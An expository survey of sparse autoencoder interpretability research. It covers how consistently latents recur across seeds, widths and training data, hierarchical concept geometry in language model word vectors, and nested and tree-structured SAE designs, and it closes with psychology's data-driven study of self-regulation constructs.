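If a model has fixed concepts and SAEs find them, then SAEs trained separately on the same model should learn many of the same latents. Researchers can test this by keeping the model the same and varying the SAE's random initialization, dictionary width or training text.

### Changing only the random seed

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

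The latents in a dictionary have no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them across dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

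Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, while two with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Agreement was lower in wider dictionaries and in those with more latents active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a sum penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. These differences help explain why earlier studies found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to changes of seed, and Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents. Paulo and Belrose point out that these results came from narrower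 dictionaries trained with a sum penalty.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in another run responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. On average, though, labels were more accurate for latents that appeared in more of the runs.

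The loss has many local minima, and the random seed influences which one training reaches. Two dictionaries can therefore work about equally well with different latents, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Different latents in the same region

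Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the latents that fail to recur in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in another run. A latent counted as reappearing if the other run had a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity to its own of at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared about 75% of the time. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the encoder directions did not have to match and partly because the model and dictionaries were different.

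About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable latents' directions lay mostly in a smaller part of activation space, and this part was similar in every run. Two SAEs may cover the same region with different latents, just as two people could measure the same floor using axes that point in different directions.

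Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with planted features. They put 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and crowded another 20 into a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though all 100 features were equally fixed in the data. A latent that fails to recur is therefore weak evidence that the model has no definite features there, since crowding can produce the same result. The experiment doesn't show that crowding causes every unstable latent in GPT-2.

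### A theory of atomic features

The strongest case for fixed units comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). The paper starts from an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the model's vector for a text equals a weighted sum of directions. Each direction belongs to one atomic feature, or atom, and its weight is the atom's strength, which is never negative. The model has M atoms in total, and at most K are present in any text. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different sets of strengths, each with at most K atoms present, never give the same vector.

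Their uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that describes every vector exactly. Any such dictionary needs at least K active latents for some texts, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M latents in total. Suppose a model has six atoms (M = 6), at most two are active in any text (K = 2), and any two can occur together at any strengths. A dictionary with only five latents would then need at least four of them for some texts.

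The theorem rules out composition only because the atoms' strengths vary. A "blue square" latent adds blue and square in a fixed ratio, so it can't exactly describe a text with a lot of blue and a little square. If the six atoms were either on or off, 15 latents, one for each pair, could describe every text with only one latent active at a time. The theorem also assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs, which is unlikely in language.

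Real SAEs have fewer latents than the model has atoms and reconstruct activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common ones. A nearly optimal dictionary with m latents includes atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As a dictionary grows, T(m) falls and more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary four times as wide is certain to include only about twice as many atoms.

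Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might invent the word "sidewalktree". That person would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree standing alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better overall, even in a small vocabulary.

Another theorem extends the principle to parents and children. It guarantees latents that are active on the same texts as the parent and each child, though their directions may differ from those of the atoms. The toy models of absorption had a different result because they made parent and child equally strong, so the parent's latent could stay off. If the child instead has strength 1 and the parent 0.4, the parent's latent would need a strength of −0.6 to correct the difference, but latents can't be negative. Peng and colleagues assume that children are sometimes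 stronger than their parents, so absorption would reduce accuracy. Whether "short" is ever stronger than "starts with S" is an open question.

The theorems depend on two further conditions. First, they compare only dictionaries whose directions are sufficiently distinct. This excludes a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square" together, which ordinary training does not rule out. Second, they fix the number of active latents at K, so there is no reward for using fewer. Dorrell's proof that splitting continues without limit relies on such a reward, so the two results describe different training objectives and can both be correct.

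### Three predictions

The theory leads to three predictions. Many latents in a narrow dictionary should reappear in every wider one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both sets of texts. And a wide enough dictionary should have latents for both parents and children.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 latents. They also raised the number of active latents from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the widest.

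Of the 4,096 latents in the fourth-narrowest dictionary, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five wider dictionaries. Matches were one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

A similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard for deciding that a latent persists. "Blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 with "square", so a "square" latent could count as persisting even if only its compositions survived. The team also compared when latents were active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. If the three colours and three shapes are equally common and independent, "square" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5, so they would fail this test. By this measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted, so composition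 can't explain most of the result.

About 30% of the latents did not persist, and the share was higher at other widths. In the dictionaries with 32,768 latents, 52% of the latents for Gemini and 61% for Nemotron had no match in at least one of the two wider dictionaries. Some of these failures may be due to seed rather than width, because the dictionaries differed in both.

The team ran simulations on artificial data with known atoms. In the version without hierarchies, and with the right number of active latents, about 94% to 96% of latents persisted by activity, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The real dictionaries fall well short of this. Either the embeddings don't fit the postulate closely, or the chosen sparsity was wrong, or real data are harder than the simulation.

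To test the second prediction, the team trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Two collections separated the datasets built from Wikipedia from the rest, two divided the datasets at random, and the fifth contained all of them. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection.

The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions at right angles to each other that account for as much of the variation as possible. Most pairs of collections had almost no matching components, and the highest share was 15%, so similar data don't automatically produce similar directions. But PCA is a very different method from SAE training, and a small change in the data can rotate its components, so the comparison doesn't show how much agreement SAE training would produce by itself.

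The third test used three hierarchies: words and their first letters, cities and their countries and continents, and species and their biological groups. For each category, the team chose the latent that detected it best on half of the examples and tested it on the other half. Average F1 was highest at a dictionary width of 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of each hierarchy. No dictionary could reliably detect a city's continent unless the text included a question such as "what continent is Lima in".

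### Parents that come back

Latents for some parents disappeared at middle widths and returned at larger ones, a pattern Peng and colleagues call mesoscale feature splitting. The clearest example is the Gemini latent for words that start with "a". The table gives the share of words on which the best "a" latent was active, for each of four word beginnings.

| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
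|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those words instead. Each one's direction included some of the general "a" direction, as in absorption.

Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of latents available for a family of concepts such as pet, cat and dog. They call these concepts atoms and mixtures of them molecules. With one latent, the best choice is a mixture of all three that is active on every pet. With two, the best choice is one latent for "pet and cat" and another for "pet and dog", so no latent is active on both animals. With three, each atom can have its own latent, and the general "pet" latent returns.

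However, the widest dictionary could also use 128 latents per text, four times as many as the narrower two. When the team allowed 128 at every width, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting. If so, the "a" latent's return is weaker evidence about the effect of width than it first appears, although it still supports the idea that the model has a general feature for "a".

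The widest Gemini dictionary also contained many apparent hierarchies, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. The team found 114,762 pairs in which a broader latent (the parent) was usually active whenever a narrower one (the child) was. A pair could qualify even if the parent was inactive in more than a quarter of the child's cases, so the search doesn't rule out partial absorption.

These results may not carry over to models that generate text. An embedding model summarises a whole text, whereas earlier experiments used activations from single tokens. In the benchmark comparisons on language models, absorption in most designs was still getting worse as dictionaries grew to about 65,000 latents. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the internal activations of language models next.

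### Can the seed results and the theory both be true?

Peng and colleagues also retrained three of their Gemini dictionaries with new seeds. Matches required a decoder similarity of at least 0.7.

| Width | Latents with a match in the second run | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of latents that match falls as the dictionary grows, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number that match rises 38-fold. Both results make sense if SAEs recover a growing set of common features and fill the rest of the dictionary with latents that depend on the seed. The theory allows for this because it guarantees recovery of only the most common atoms.

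The seed results do conflict with the stronger claim that every latent in a wide dictionary is an atom. This matters for the account of molecules, in which Peng and colleagues use the latents of the widest Gemini dictionary as stand-ins for atoms. They did not retrain that dictionary with another seed, but the trend in the table suggests that many of its latents would not recur if they did.

Paulo and Belrose think that dictionaries diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues expect wider dictionaries to recover more of the same atoms. One way to test this would be to follow the latents that have no match at one width. If Peng and colleagues are right, most of the features those latents represent should have stable latents in a much wider dictionary with a suitable sparsity.

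### Could recurrence have another cause?

The recurrence of latents in a trained model depends on something the model has learned, not just on the SAE training method and the text. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents collapsed. The latents could still have convincing labels, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments on random networks.

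This control does not show whether the recurring latents are atoms, because every SAE may learn the same combination of two features that often occur together. The narrowest Gemini dictionaries may be an example. Of their 512 latents, 470 matched across seeds, but only 303 had a match in every wider dictionary. At least 167 latents recurred in a second run but did not persist as the dictionary grew. Some may have failed to persist by chance, since persistence required a match in eight dictionaries, but mixtures that break up in wider dictionaries would give the same result.

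Artificial data could show how often training bias makes the same latents recur when they are not atoms. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, some SAEs explained most of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features. If the wrong latents were the same in every run, that would show that training bias can have this effect. For the second prediction, a useful control would be to train SAEs on a randomly weighted embedding model's embeddings of different texts. Peng and colleagues had no such control.

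### Common latents can be redundant

The latents that recur most tend to be the most frequently active, so it matters whether heavily used latents are good units. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs with this question in mind. They argue that a dictionary should consist of atomic interpretable units, with latents and concepts matched one to one. In their view, it should also cover all the concepts, contain no unused latents and activate only a few latents at a time.

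They ranked latents by dominance, the average share of a dictionary's total activity that comes from one latent. To test a latent's label, they asked a language model to use the label to order three texts by how strongly each activates the latent. The model got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would give about 17%. The difference between the two groups is small, but it persisted when they compared latents that were active equally often.

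Dominant latents were also more likely to duplicate one another. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active latent.

Some of these pairs are active on different inputs, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, but the latents were active 316 and 57 times in total and only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations changed the output in nearly the same way.

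Comparing only decoder directions can overstate how often features recur across dictionaries. Two latents in one dictionary might both match a single latent for determiners in another, even though each covers only some of its cases. One-to-one matching prevents the double count, but it could still count one of these partial latents as a match.

The article and possessive features are redundant if we want a single concept for determiners, but not if we want to distinguish between kinds of determiner. Zhang and Wang's criteria are based on the assumption that each layer has an ideal number of concepts, but they don't include a way to find that number.

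### Making dictionaries agree

SAE design strongly affects how many latents recur. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, every dictionary had 16,384 latents, and the dictionaries below had a similar number of latents active at once.

| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
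| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most consistent design was also the least accurate. Longer training made TopK more consistent, but after 10 billion tokens about 8% of its latents were still unstable, and that share had nearly stopped falling.

Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained almost as much variance. During that training, some latents moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

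Other researchers have changed how SAEs are trained. Gerasimov and colleagues describe one method that ties each latent to typical examples in the data and another that puts the latents in a fixed order of importance. A third trains the SAE on text the model generated, in case outside text contains material foreign to the model.

Dictionaries can agree more without being closer to the model's own features. Two SAEs trained with the same seed and data agree perfectly because they are copies. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs started from the same seed, which may make its dictionaries look more alike than independent ones would. A method that imposes an order or a set of anchors could have a similar effect. Applying such a method to a network with random weights would be a good check. If the dictionaries agreed just as well there, the agreement would come from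 the method.

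## Do models hold general concepts alongside specific ones?

A language model may represent concepts at several levels of detail at once, with a direction for "animal" as well as one for "bird", in which case no single level is the right one. In the ablations on "short", for example, the model used a general S direction to spell a specific word. SAEs are a poor way to find more examples, because their training rewards dropping the general latent or leaving out some of the cases it should cover. A model's word vectors offer evidence that doesn't depend on SAEs.

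### The angle between "animal" and "bird"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model's computation. The model has a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of the final activation with each of these vectors and gives a higher probability to tokens with a larger dot product.

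They define a concept's vector by its effect on the next word. Adding the animal vector a to the activation should make animal words more likely but leave the odds of "robin" against "dog" unchanged. The logarithm of those odds changes by

a · (g(robin) − g(dog))

which must therefore be zero. The same holds for any two animal words, so all of them have the same dot product with a. In this idealised picture, "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", which gives the concept definite membership. Park and colleagues expect real models to scatter animal words around the common value.

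They also proved that if b is the vector for "bird", then

a · (b − a) = 0

So the bird vector is the animal vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. In the toy model of absorption, the parent and child directions were also at right angles, and the SAE merged them. A model could therefore have the structure that Park and colleagues describe, and an ordinary SAE could still hide part of it.

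To test the theory on Google's Gemma 2B, the team used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They "whitened" the word vectors, rescaling them to vary equally in all directions. Then they estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and measured the held-out 30% and random words along it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. For most noun categories, the held-out members scored close to 1 and the random words close to 0. When the team shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0. Results for Llama 3 8B were largely the same.

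In another test, the team added the vector from one parent category to another. This substantially changed the odds between words from the two parents but not the odds between words from two of their child categories. But at the model's last step, this result follows by arithmetic from the word vectors, whatever the text, so it doesn't show that earlier layers use "animal" to work out what to predict.

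### Would random words give the same result?

The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objected that the right angles also appear with random, untrained word vectors. Gemma's word vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and almost any two random directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

Park agreed in a reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and described new ones. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because the prediction concerns the difference b − a. If a and b are unrelated vectors of equal length, b − a has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with a. When the team paired each child with a random parent, the similarity was not zero either.

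Another baseline was more of a problem for the theory. The right angles appeared again when the team filled the categories with random words but kept the overlaps between them, so that {dog, sandwich, running} might be a child of {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the six words have vectors of length 1 at right angles, and each category's vector is the average of its words. The parent's vector has a squared length of 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. Its dot product with the child's vector is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6), which is also 1/6. Then

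a · (b − a) = 1/6 − 1/6 = 0

The words have nothing in common, but the same three words went into both averages.

The team therefore estimated parents and children from separate words. The right angles then disappeared for random categories but remained for real ones. In the simplified example, if the parent's vector comes only from "France", "scientist" and "diamond", the similarity is −0.71 again. Real categories keep their right angles because bird words contain the animal direction even when they were not used to estimate it. The test on held-out words had already shown this more directly. This shared direction is the best evidence for a general concept, and the right angles add little to it.

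*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also reported that opposites were at right angles. Words for joy clustered around zero along the sadness direction, where one would expect negative values. Park replied that the plot used directions for sadness and for all emotions, but none for joy. With vectors for both sadness and joy, "sadness" had a similarity of 0.68 with the difference between them, which is far from a right angle. "Sadness" and "joy" had a similarity of 0.22, so the model does not place them in opposite directions either.

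### A hierarchy from word counts

Even if the hierarchy is real, the model may not have a special mechanism for it. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) explain the hierarchy by how often words appear near each other. Their theory applies to word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on these counts.

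Words that are closer in WordNet tend to occur together more often. For a family of words about organisms, Nava and Wyart fitted the curve

M = 1.967 e^(−1.235 d)

where d is the number of steps between two words in the tree and M measures how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. Each additional step reduces M by about 71%.

Consider just "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", so M is 0.166. "Bird" and "flower" are four steps apart, so M is 0.014. For a word and itself, M is 1.967. We can now calculate how much the word vectors vary along two different contrasts (the eigenvalues of the table of M values):

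- animals against plants: 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.11
- "bird" against "fish": 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

The broad division accounts for more variation than the fine one. Nava and Wyart proved that, in regular trees, the main contrasts come in order from coarse to fine as long as M is positive and falls with distance. They compared this prediction with Gemma 2B's word vectors, using many 15-word trees from WordNet. It matched much better than when they shuffled the words. Vectors built from the fitted curve alone also reproduced the nearly right angles that Park and colleagues had found.

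A model learns its concepts from text, so a structure that comes from word counts can still be the model's own. But the geometry alone is no longer evidence that the model processes "animal" and "bird" separately. The theory also gives no reason to treat one level of generality as privileged. Finer contrasts are weaker, and word2vec vectors with more dimensions include more of them. How finely such a system divides concepts therefore depends partly on how many dimensions it has.

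Both studies assign one vector to each word, without any context. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to intermediate layers and to multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart's summary, a linear transformation of a model's hidden activations can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a specific one. Like a successful probe, this shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it.

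### Nested dictionaries

If a model has concepts at several levels of generality, a good dictionary should have latents for all of them. General latents sometimes reappear in very wide ordinary dictionaries, as the one for words starting with "a" did. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, are meant to keep general latents at every width.

The latents have a fixed order, and the researcher chooses several cut-off points, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and the whole dictionary. Each of these groups must reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. The reconstruction loss is the sum

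L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + …

where x̂₁ uses only the first group, x̂₂ the first two cut-offs' worth of latents, and so on. An early latent for "starts with S" can't leave "short" to a later latent, because the first group would then lose the S direction on that word.

The toy model with a parent on 25% of inputs and a child on 5% shows the size of this effect. Suppose the first group contains only the parent's latent. If that latent is active whenever the parent is present, the first reconstruction misses only the child, and its average squared error is 0.05. With absorption, the latent is off whenever the child is present, so the first reconstruction misses both the parent and the child on those inputs, and the error rises to 0.10. An ordinary SAE's loss doesn't include the error of this first reconstruction, and its full reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption.

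The first group of latents is in effect a narrow SAE, though, so hedging, or mixing parts of the child features into these latents, can lower its error. The nested loss therefore discourages absorption but can encourage hedging.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several SAE designs on GPT-2 Small, each with about 24,000 latents. Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs at every sparsity level tested, and fewer latents that stood for combinations. We would expect Matryoshka SAEs to reconstruct activations less accurately, since their early latents have to serve several reconstructions at once. They did reconstruct activations clearly less well than the paper's own design, but that design also has a nested loss, so nesting is probably not the only reason.

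### When is one latent the parent of another?

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't include a record of which specific latents belong under which general ones, so researchers usually work this out after training by looking for a latent that is active on nearly all the inputs where another is active. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage and show that it can link unrelated latents.

One of their examples is a latent active on about 20% of tokens, with no meaning they could identify. It counted as the parent of most of the interpretable latents they checked against it, because those latents were active only when it was. Another example is a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children covered more specific times, but a third responded to words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also weakly active on these words, which was enough for perfect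 coverage.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognise the inputs on which the child latent is active, and take the probe's direction q as the direction of the child's concept. If c and p are the decoder directions of the child and parent, the score is

min(q · c, q · p)

Taking the smaller value means both latents must help represent the concept. The time latent's direction had little similarity to the probe for political words, so that pair scored low. However, the probe is trained on the child latent's activity, so q depends on how the dictionary divides the inputs. The condition can reject an incoherent pair, but it can't establish that the model has a separate concept for the child latent.

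Their Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. It arranges its latents in layers, and each latent has at most one parent, which is in an earlier layer. If a parent is off, the SAE sets its children to zero. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer must reconstruct the activation together with the layers before it. During training, latents that haven't been active for 10 million tokens move to new parents, preferably ones that are active often or reconstruct poorly.

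Cao and colleagues compared designs by sampling 100 parent latents from the more active half of each dictionary. A parent-child pair passed if both latents were among the five whose directions best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. Their advantage remained when the team ignored the built-in tree and searched for pairs by coverage, so it doesn't come only from having a list of parents.

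Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs at avoiding absorption and splitting, and slightly worse at avoiding combinations. They reconstructed activations more accurately than either Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which suggests they cover different cases. But many latents were never active, and the finished trees still contained pairs that failed the reconstruction condition.

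A child in a Tree SAE can't be active without its parent, so perfect coverage is a result of the design. The spelling test for absorption is more informative about the model, because the correct answers come from the words themselves.

### Concepts with more than one parent

A tree gives each latent at most one parent, but many concepts fit under several. A penguin, for example, is both a bird and a sea animal. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lets each latent have any number of parents, including none.

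For each child, their method compares sets of possible parents. All the parents in a set must usually be active when the child is, and together they must account for much of what the child adds to the reconstruction. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide, which excludes redundant copies. The method chooses a set only if it outperforms the others by a margin, so it assigns two parents only when together they explain the child better than either does alone.

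The method then changes the dictionary to fit the graph by splitting each child's direction into parts along its parents' directions and a remainder. For example, if the child has strength 2 and its direction contains 0.5 of a parent's, that parent's strength rises by 1 and the child keeps the remainder. This undoes some absorption without changing the reconstruction. The method then recomputes the graph and repeats the process until the graph and dictionary stop changing. But the first condition could miss the most severe cases, because a general feature that is inactive on all of a child's inputs would not qualify as its parent.

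Shen and colleagues report that the method recovered every set of parents in a toy model. In language models, adding or removing its latents also had stronger effects on the output than adding or removing ordinary latents. Those effects are evidence that the latents represent something the model uses, but they are weaker evidence about the links between latents, since a latent could have a strong effect even if the graph gave it the wrong parents.

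### Is the hierarchy the model's own?

Any dictionary contains a hierarchy of some kind. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats each latent as the set of inputs that activate it. Some of these sets, or their overlaps, lie inside others, so we can always arrange them from general to specific. According to the paper, this order reflects the geometry of the dictionary's activations and need not match human meanings.

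Building a hierarchy into the SAE makes the problem worse. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a general concept of "dog" with corgis and greyhounds under it to motivate its design, the H-SAE. The H-SAE has a set of high-level latents, each with its own small SAE for more specific concepts. Grandien and colleagues tested the H-SAE alongside designs without a built-in hierarchy, for which they inferred parents and children from coverage.

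They measured how specific a latent is by calculating how similar the images that activate it are to one another. The images that activate a child latent should be more alike than those that activate its parent. The table gives results for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at depth 3 or more | Are children more specific than parents? |
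|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | Usually |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 2 | About as often as chance |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | Clearly between the top two levels, less so below |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | Almost never |

The H-SAE produced the largest but least meaningful hierarchy. It gave each of 361 parents exactly 16 children, and the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear interpretation. Parents and children were reliably active together, but only because the design required it. The Matryoshka SAE with nested widths mostly learned abstract latents, so keeping latents general did not by itself produce a series of levels.

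The TopK result is better evidence for a hierarchy in the model, because about a third of the latents formed sensible groups even though nothing in TopK training encourages parent-child relationships. The overall pattern was similar for two other image encoders, which led Grandien and colleagues to attribute absorption and the other difficulties more to SAE training than to the activations.

Some unexpected groups also appear to come from the model. In the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, a latent for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under it. A person designing a hierarchy of images would be unlikely to group things that look so different, but CLIP learned from captions, where they share a word. In the same dictionary, angels were under "birds", probably because of their wings. These are selected examples, though, and Grandien and colleagues also found groups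 of latents that just happened to be active together.

Researchers could measure how often these designs report a hierarchy that doesn't exist. They could train a Tree SAE on synthetic data whose features have no parents or children, then count how many pairs pass both of its conditions. They could also train one on a network with random weights. Shen and colleagues' method has an advantage in such a test because it can give a latent no parents, while an H-SAE always returns a full set of children.

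Researchers could compare the two levels by intervening in a middle layer, using probes to find the directions as in the test for a general "dog" feature. Adding the animal direction should strengthen general predictions about animals, such as that they eat and breathe, without raising the probability of birds relative to mammals. Adding the difference between the bird and mammal directions should change predictions about feathers and fur without changing the general ones. If only the second intervention worked, "animal" might be just what the bird and mammal directions have in common, with no role of its own in the model.

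## What did psychologists find when they let data group their tests?

Psychologists also have to decide how finely to divide what they study. They use tests to measure constructs, which are quantities such as working memory or impulsivity. Researchers usually begin with a construct and then choose tests for it. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) point out that a researcher who gives people only tests of impulsivity may find several kinds of impulsivity, but has little chance of finding that impulsivity was the wrong category.

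Psychologists have also drawn opposite conclusions from equally strong correlations between tests, with some taking them as support for a construct and others as a reason to reject it. To decide, they would need to know whether tests of one construct correlate more with each other than with tests of other constructs.

The names of tests can also mislead researchers. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. For example, a questionnaire and a computer task may both be labelled "impulsivity" but measure different things. The jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because they have different names. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation* (Warschburger, Busching and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in research on self-regulation, the ability to control one's thoughts, feelings and actions to reach goals.

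### Factors and clusters

Factor analysis starts from how scores vary between people. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the same ability may contribute to both. The method describes each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved quantities, called factors:

score = average + l₁F₁ + l₂F₂ + … + error

F₁ is a person's level on the first factor, which varies from person to person, and l₁ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the test is related to that factor. The loadings are the same for everyone. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers don't specify in advance which tests belong together. They name each factor afterwards, from the tests with the highest loadings on it.

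The data don't determine the directions of the factors. Suppose a test has a loading of 0.6 on each of two independent factors, which together explain 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 of its variance. If we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, the test can have a loading of 0.85 on one factor and 0 on the other, and the factors still explain 0.72. The test then looks like a pure measure of one ability instead of a mixture of two. Both versions fit the data equally well, so researchers choose a rotation that makes the loadings easy to interpret.

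Hierarchical clustering joins the most similar variables first, then joins the resulting groups, until all of them belong to one tree. Eisenberg's team defined the distance between two variables as

distance = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between their factor loadings. Because the formula ignores the sign of r, a measure of impulsivity can be close to a measure of self-control even if one is high when the other is low. To get separate clusters, researchers have to cut the tree. Cutting it near the trunk gives a few broad clusters, and cutting it near the tips gives many narrow ones.

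### 522 people and 59 measures

Eisenberg and colleagues recruited 522 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The participants completed 37 tasks and 22 surveys, from which the team calculated 193 variables. These included general measures of personality, memory and learning, so that the team could see whether self-regulation was a coherent category and, if so, where its boundaries were. Within four months, 150 participants repeated all the tasks and surveys.

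The surveys asked people to describe themselves, while the tasks recorded what they did, such as how quickly they could stop themselves from pressing a key. The two sets of results were almost unrelated, though they should be related if both kinds of measure reflect self-regulation. The team couldn't predict either set from the other, so they analysed them separately.

| | Surveys | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
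| Measures | 22 | 37 |
| Variables | 64 | 129 |
| Factors | 12 | 5 |
| Clusters | 12 | 15 |
| Variance explained by the factors | 58% | 23% |
| The same, adjusted for unreliable variables | 86% | 68% |
| Average R² for real-world outcomes | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The outcomes in the last row include drinking, smoking, obesity, mental health and income. The team calculated R² (the share of variance explained) for people they had left out when fitting the model. R² ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 for surveys, depending on the outcome, and never exceeded 0.06 for tasks.

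Different outcomes also depended on different survey factors. Emotional control was enough to predict mental health, whereas binge drinking was related to risk perception, sensitivity to rewards, and social and ethical risk-taking. The team concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent construct. They thought it may be a label for many situations that have little in common except that people's desires conflict with their goals.

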